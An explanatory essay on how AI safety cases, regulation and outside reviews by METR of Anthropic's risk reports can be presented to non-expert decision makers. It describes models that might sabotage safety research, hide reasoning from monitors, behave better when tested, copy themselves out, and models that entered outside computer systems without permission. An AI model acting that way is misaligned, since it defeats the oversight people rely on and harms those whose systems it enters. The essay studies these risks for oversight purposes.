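# Presenting AI safety evidence so that non-expert decision makers can weigh it

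## Who has to judge AI safety claims, and what they are given

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the kind behind popular chatbots, now publish long documents arguing that these systems are safe enough to use. The documents mostly cover catastrophic dangers, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or a model that acts against its own operators. Engineers and scientists inside the companies write the arguments. Most of the company directors, regulators, legislators and customers who have to act on them could not rerun any of the tests.

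Judges, juries, patients and managers of space programmes have long had to weigh technical evidence they could not reproduce, and researchers have studied how well they did it. Very few such studies have used AI safety arguments, so most of the evidence on how to present them well comes from other fields.

### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out evidence and reasoning to show that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The form comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace it to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in those industries had traditionally shown safety by following fixed design rules, but critics came to think that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of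 the whole system. A developer who writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, not just list the procedures followed or supply test results.

Every safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is the tests, data or judgments on which the case rests, and the argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. (Buhl and colleagues list the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds, as a separate part. In the example below it sits inside the top claim.)

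Suppose that a company called Larkfield wants to sell access to a model called Heron, both of them invented, and that the worry is an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Over the next twelve months Heron, sold through Larkfield's chat service, will not make a crippling attack on a hospital's computers unacceptably more likely. |
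| Sub-claim 1 | Heron cannot carry out such an attack by itself. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | Larkfield's staff set Heron to attack a copy of a hospital network fifty times. It never reached the patient records. |
| Sub-claim 2 | Heron gives a human attacker little help beyond what is already freely available. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Forty computing students tried to break into the same copy, twenty with Heron and twenty with only a search engine. Three of the first group succeeded and two of the second. |
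| Defeater | Larkfield stopped each of the fifty attempts after one hour. A real attacker could leave Heron running for a week. |

The argument connects the rows. An attack involving Heron must come from either Heron acting alone or a person using it, so if neither route has become much more dangerous, the top claim holds.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them. The defeater in the table undermines the step from "failed within an hour" to "cannot". It doesn't affect the test result, since Heron did fail fifty times. Larkfield could answer it by running longer tests, or by narrowing the claim to a version of the service that cuts off every task after an hour. If it does neither, sub-claim 1 loses most of its support.

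Apart from the time limit, the evidence is also weaker than it looks because both tests were small. If Heron's true chance of success were about 6 in 100, about one in twenty such tests would still end with no successes in 50 attempts. With twenty students on each side, the second test could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. A statistician would see this at once, but a company director may well be reassured by "0 out of 50".

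Real cases have many more branches, and engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram goals, strategies, context and evidence. AI cases are also getting harder to make. Heron's case rests largely on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to do the damage. Buhl and colleagues expected most early AI cases to take this form and the argument to fail as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards hold, or that a capable model will not misuse what it can do, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting either claim. The inability argument is now getting weaker, at least for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

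### From developer to public

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people who must decide. They also recommend that developers consider sharing a version with the public, redacted if necessary.

Larkfield's own safety team decides which dangers to test for, which tests to run and when to stop. Only this team sees everything, including the tests that nobody wrote up. But it cannot check everything, because nobody yet understands in detail how such models work inside, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. The team also works for a company that wants to sell the product, which is why Buhl and colleagues want separate groups within a company to write, review and stress-test a case.

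An external reviewer is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines the case and reports on it. The reviewer has to decide whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim, and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims. Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should repeat some of the tests themselves. A reviewer with access to Heron and to Larkfield's logs would probably find the one-hour limit in an afternoon. A reviewer with only the written case might never learn of it, and would have no way to know about a test that Larkfield ran and left out. An outside ethics board has less to gain from a favourable answer than an internal safety team, but it also has less time and less practice with the models.

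Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from other industries is that safety cases without capable reviewers can suffer badly from errors and from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes. One remedy they mention is to have a third party write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and to give the regulator both documents.

The board of directors has to decide whether to release Heron. It receives the case and, ideally, the reviewer's report. Directors can compare the two and ask questions, but they cannot rerun the attack on the copied network, and most could not say whether fifty attempts is many or few. In practice, much of their task is to judge whether the reviewer was competent, whether Larkfield gave the reviewer enough access and time, and whom to believe when the reviewer and the safety team disagree.

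A regulator has to decide whether the company has met its legal duties, and sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision maker. A nuclear regulator, for example, must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. AI regulators are in a weaker position because most of the experts work for the companies, which also pay better. Regulators' ability to check a company's claims also depends on what information the law lets them demand.

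Members of the public have to decide whether to use the model and whether to press for stricter rules, but they see the least evidence. Redaction, the removal of information from a document before outsiders see it, can protect real secrets, since a full account of how Heron attacks hospitals would help criminals. But readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph would have strengthened or undermined the case.

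Legislators are often in much the same position as the public, but they can summon witnesses. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven members, opened an inquiry into AI safety. According to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), committee members first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain that they had left over safety concerns. The members immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from senior officials and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. They could not test any of these accounts themselves, and they sent a report to the printer four weeks later.

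### What the law puts before these readers

California has the best-known law on the subject, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required third-party audits and shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify" and led to SB 53.

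SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good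 faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Readers in California therefore get summaries and can find out whether an outsider took part, though outside involvement isn't required. Some companies publish more, including full risk reports. If Larkfield were large enough, it could truthfully write that Heron had failed in all fifty attempts, without mentioning the one-hour limit. The ban on misleading statements might well cover that omission, but the attorney general would first have to learn about the limit from somebody.

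ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint. SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, but officials have no systematic way to verify that they comply, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. John Bailey is more favorable in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He regards compulsory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible, because transparency can be the right starting point even if it leaves officials unable to verify compliance. But the lack of verification is most of the problem for a reader who cannot redo the technical work.

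New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the difficulties of putting SB 53 into practice have become clearer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law should produce evidence in the meantime, but how much depends on choices California is still making, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework, and how to sort incident reports. A vague framework gives outsiders almost nothing to hold a company to. On coverage, FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier draft let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, whereas the final text only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law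 didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported one consequence of the law's narrow reach that September.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Few people could provide that capacity, and they move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' summaries, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

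California has begun to provide for independent review of AI safety. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, mentions two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The release also announces recommendations that go much further. Under these, which were still proposals in late 2026, the state itself would set baseline standards, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and officials could order an emergency shutdown.

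In the European Union, independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the European market, a signatory prepares a model report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Alan Chan notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a March 2026 GovAI brief, that signatories commit to describing how they intend the model to behave. The report must also justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable, document its assessments and safeguards, include available reports from external evaluators, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer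 hold.

That last item comes close to requiring defeaters, and SB 53 has no equivalent. On paper, a European official therefore gets something much closer to a safety case than a Californian newspaper reader does. European newspaper readers don't, because signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act lets the Commission enforce the underlying duties with fines from 2 August 2026, so by the end of that year penalties had been available for only a few months.

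Britain has no law of this kind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, several of which affect the chain of readers. Nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds, so Larkfield could choose what "unacceptably" means in its top claim. Government has no statutory right of access to models. The MPs also found that safety claims lack independent verification and that evidence of safety is absent before release. The list of missing powers describes current British law and needs little further proof, but the committee's wider claim, that people will not take up AI widely unless government manages its risks better, is a political judgment.

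AISI has partly filled these gaps through voluntary cooperation, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls invaluable but does not think sufficient. The institute is not a regulator, and it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, likewise stress that it depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

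### Three tests of a good presentation

Laws of this kind can give readers more and better documents, but there is little evidence on whether readers can then tell a strong case from a weak one. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that empirical evidence for this is scarce. Practitioners' approval is a weak test of effectiveness, because people can like a format that makes them no better at catching a bad argument. It is more useful to ask whether a presentation leaves readers with understanding, sensitivity to evidence quality, and calibrated confidence.

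Understanding is the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can ask questions that have right answers. A director who has understood Heron's case can say that the top claim covers only twelve months of use through the chat service, and what would happen to that claim if sub-claim 1 failed.

Sensitivity to evidence quality is how much a reader's judgment changes when the evidence becomes stronger or weaker. To measure it, a researcher could write two versions of Heron's case that differ only in how strong the testing is. In the weak version, Larkfield's staff stop every attempt after an hour. In the strong version, an outside team lets each attempt run for a week, and Heron still fails. The researcher would randomly assign each reader to one version and measure the gap between the two groups' average judgments. Readers can overreact to a small flaw, so a bigger gap is not always better.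 How far a judgment should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated regulator gives each of a hundred claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, about eighty should be. Calibration is hard to measure for catastrophic risk. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues give the example of treating a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or more per year. No regulator will live long enough to find out whether their confidence about such a figure was justified. Researchers have to use questions that will be settled sooner, such as whether an outside team will reproduce a test result, or whether somebody will get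 round a safeguard within six months. Buhl and colleagues already want developers to track similar numbers after release, for instance by comparing how often a model refuses harmful requests with the rate assumed in the safety case.

A reader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a regulator knows that 70 per cent of the cases that reach her office are sound, so she gives each one a 70 per cent chance of being sound. She is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone tell the good cases from the bad. Another regulator might rank the cases in exactly the right order but be far too confident about all of them. Either regulator might still be able to recite every claim in the file.

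Persuasiveness does not belong on the list. Suppose Larkfield tests two formats on readers, with equal numbers of strong and weak cases. Readers given a glossy summary approve 80 per cent of the strong cases and 75 per cent of the weak ones. Readers given a plainer document that lists the defeaters approve 60 per cent of the strong cases and 20 per cent of the weak ones. The summary is far more persuasive, but its readers decide wrongly 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the plainer document.

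The plain document fails to win approval for 40 per cent of sound cases, which a developer might call unfair. People lose the benefits of a safe system when a board or regulator turns it down. Sensitivity to evidence quality already accounts for this loss, because the gap in approval between strong and weak cases widens when a format wins more approval for strong cases and no more for weak ones. A count of approvals does not distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Developers write most safety cases and choose how to present them, and a developer that chose its format by approval rate would choose the glossy summary.

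## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing risk reports in October 2025. In them, it assesses the catastrophic risks of its own models and explains its reasoning. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. Because METR also saw unpublished material, outsiders can use its reviews to compare what the public could read with what a reviewer knew. The reviews record the judgment of METR's specialists. METR didn't test how non-experts, such as company directors or legislators, would interpret the evidence.

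### From the pilot to the August 2026 report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. They assessed the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

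The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and much of its argument relied on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic listed nine routes to disaster and gave three general reasons why all were unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

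In February 2026 Anthropic prepared another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons. In April Anthropic judged the overall risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

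Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the situation as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. A newcomer who sees only the word "low" will probably feel reassured, even though the rating is one step worse than before.

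### The misalignment argument in eight claims

The misalignment section of the August report deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model might, for instance, hold back effort on safety research, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. The argument that all this is improbable consists of eight claims, which in plain words are:

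| Claim | What Anthropic asserts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat on purpose the oversight that Anthropic relies on. |
| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low. |
| 3 | It is very unlikely that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour in general. |
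| 4 | The expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed because it appears only in particular situations is low. |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3. |
| 7 | Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe is good enough. |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low. |

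The total risk is a sum. Claim 7 covers routes that are missing from the list, and claim 8 covers deliberate tampering. The rest comes from three kinds of accidental misalignment: known, missed and general, or missed and confined to particular situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that safeguards fail

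Anthropic has seen examples of misalignment, so its argument about this known misalignment depends on the harm being small (claim 2) and the safeguards working (claim 5). For general misalignment that it may have missed, Anthropic relies on the misalignment being very unlikely (claim 3), with modest help from safeguards (claim 6), and does not argue that the harm would be small.

Claim 1 does not appear in the product, but most of the other claims depend on it. Much of Anthropic's evidence is that nobody has caught the models doing something terrible, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that tests missed general misalignment and a 40 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to contain it. The product is 0.8 per cent. If the models are good at hiding, tests were less likely to catch the problem and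 monitors are less likely to stop it. The figures might then be 10 and 90 per cent, and the product would be 9 per cent, about eleven times as high. A reader who thinks claims 3 and 6 are independent won't expect an error in claim 1 to weaken both.

Anthropic grades its claims in words rather than numbers, so it is not obvious how to combine them. It words claim 3 as "very unlikely" and supports it with four sub-claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger wording is legitimate if the four sub-claims give separate reasons. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and sees two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of safety. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and the chance of misalignment falls to about 6 per cent. If the second merely repeats the first, the chance falls only to 20 per cent. Anthropic's sub-claims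 overlap to some extent. One is based on the good record of earlier models and another on tests of the current ones, and both assume that Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment. Readers also attach very different numbers to a word like "unlikely", so two directors could accept the same claim with different estimates of the risk in mind.

Near the end of the section, Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so behave better in them than in real use. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. These limitations are defeaters, in that the first would undermine claim 1 if true, and the last would undermine claim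 4. But Anthropic puts them on pages 67 to 69, about forty pages after it first sets out the claims, so readers have to connect each limitation with the claim it threatens.

After its overall rating, Anthropic includes about two pages in which its own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. Claude's approval would be weak evidence, since the assessment is about whether Claude models can deceive the people who check them. A specific criticism from Claude is more useful, because people can check it without trusting Claude.

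### METR's first reviews

METR published its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the same day as the pilot report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, sample data from alignment tests of the models, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability.

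One item on the checklist concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intent. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out and still misbehave. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader with only the written report would have had no reason to question the first answer.

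METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, so the check was weak, but it noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic was too confident in its tests, because Opus 4 could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing any of it down. METR considered such reasoning unlikely, partly because the model was so limited. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

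METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, this time with access to a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It published one review of the report as of 11 February and another of a revised text it received on 3 March, so readers can see what Anthropic wrote before revising it.

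### One missing answer

METR's review of May 2026 shows most clearly what an outside reader can add. It covers the part of the February risk report on automated research, which considers the danger that AI systems able to do research by themselves might speed up AI development, or another risky science, beyond anyone's control. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low.

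Anthropic's evidence was mostly a survey of 16 of its own staff, because models now scored so well on most of its tests of independent work that those tests could no longer rule anything out. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Five people gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

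METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects that sentence. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate wording: after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, and one did not directly answer.

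A single answer out of 16 has little effect on the risk, but it affects a lay reader's impression more, because "none" sounds unanimous and a reader can't tell from the sentence that there was a gap. METR found the gap only because it asked how the follow-up had gone.

Other faults in the survey weakened Anthropic's argument more. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all fifteen respondents had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is far from a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1 per cent, or letting respondents write in any number.

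Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. It could correct their misunderstandings, but it had no chance to correct somebody who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The form may also have influenced people's answers, because its title named the danger level in question and its key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had found in its own trials with software developers that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

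Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that models might carry out all the experiments while people set the direction. That could be enough to speed up progress dangerously, even if Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's whole job.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

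A director could easily remember only that METR agreed with the conclusion and overlook the separate question of whether the company had shown it to be true. That question matters most to a regulator who needs to know if the company's methods will work next time. The outside evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, because it depended on months of public use.

METR's rating table helps by having separate columns for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with the claim. Its severity scale is less helpful, because a reader who scans the table for the worst grade finds none, even though METR thought the report failed to prove its conclusion. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is likely to change the key conclusion, and it rated no problem critical because it accepted that conclusion based on outside evidence.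 METR wrote that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

METR again published two reviews, an original and an update that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the update, METR moved the miscounted answer to a footnote and an appendix and graded the information "sufficient". It recommended that readers use the original review.

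### The reviews of October and November 2026

The eight-claim argument received an outside review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as grounds for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that the company had kept out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker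 than the public evidence implied.

Agreement on those grounds won't last long, because the reason that persuaded METR will be weaker for the next, more capable model. Good safeguards, by contrast, might protect people against that model too.

On 5 November METR published two documents about automated research, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

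Anthropic's published August report was worded more firmly than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The published report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which is what a regulator most needs to know when an estimate is close to a threshold.

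METR also published its own investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

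The published estimate is based on an index that combines many test scores. METR put the rate of growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

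These published figures are consistent with either a large acceleration or almost none. METR's stronger conclusion depended on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since faster rivals would make the problem worse. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so full publication might have led to more disagreement.

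### What the public versions left out

The August report runs to 186 pages, but press coverage mostly focused on one fact, the change in the misalignment rating. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and according to the outlet's headline, contractors had 133 million chats with the filters off over eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long guide for his blog's readers, Mowshowitz highlighted items in the fifth section, including an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and training that had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, a problem METR had asked about a year before. Both bear on whether Anthropic's monitoring can be trusted, but a reader who opened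 only the misalignment section would have missed them.

Redactions are harder for readers to deal with than length. In the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the text with and without the proposed redactions and asked for comments on them. METR judged that the redactions were small, matched the reasons the company gave in public, and struck a fair balance with the need for transparency. Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred. When METR said that one redaction affected its conclusions, the company published a description of what it had removed. A lay reader could take the missing text largely on trust because a reviewer who had read it had said whether it mattered.

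METR's own reports have also contained redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions. METR could not say this in November, but it provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gave readers a rough idea of what was missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR reported that it saw no clear bottleneck, but outsiders cannot check this against the redacted analysis.

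Anthropic's power over what METR could publish changed from one review to the next:

| Review | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text under a nondisclosure agreement, on the informal understanding that it was looking for leaked secrets | Changed nothing |
| May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Redact any part or veto publication | Neither, but METR made minor changes after the company's comments |
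| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that this had happened | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR wrote in its May review that it aimed to move away from general veto rights, but the October review was still subject to one. Even an unused veto matters, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and can't tell from them whether it blocked a harsher one. In May, METR was allowed to say publicly that it was working on a review, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Such permission is a very small concession for the developer, and it removes much of the danger that a veto goes unnoticed.

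### METR's independence and the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared the plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to it at once. In October Anthropic set out its plans in the announcement "An update on independent evaluators". Jurkovic and colleagues noted that METR had agreed to do their review before that announcement, that they had not had the access it described, and that they expected different terms in future.

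*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent, has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The law would not let accountants audit people they had lived with or dated. Gyges also calls the proposal so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but offers little evidence of such an intention.

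METR has been open about much of this. On its website, it lists the five large AI companies it has worked with and acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It accepted tokens from Anthropic for the November assessment but no payment. Forgoing a fee removes one well-known source of bias, but a reviewer that needs a company's permission to see anything still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. When METR published its first review, it also conceded that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

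METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it suggested that the company had probably understated how close it was to its own threshold. But METR did not reject any of Anthropic's conclusions in these reviews, and the record doesn't show whether a reviewer without those ties would have. Gyges has a fair point about staffing. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, on a question that METR itself could answer only with high uncertainty.

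The hardest objection to answer is that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. METR had access to Anthropic because Anthropic allowed it, and could publish what Anthropic did not redact. Employee-like access would let METR learn more, but Anthropic would still decide whether to allow it and what to redact.

More access can still be valuable, partly because a company has to organize its material before anyone else looks at it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and disclosed three cases in which a model had got into real outside computer systems without permission. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained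 a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic and METR had therefore assessed that model's sabotage risk in February and March without knowing about the case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

### Publishing evidence or verifying claims

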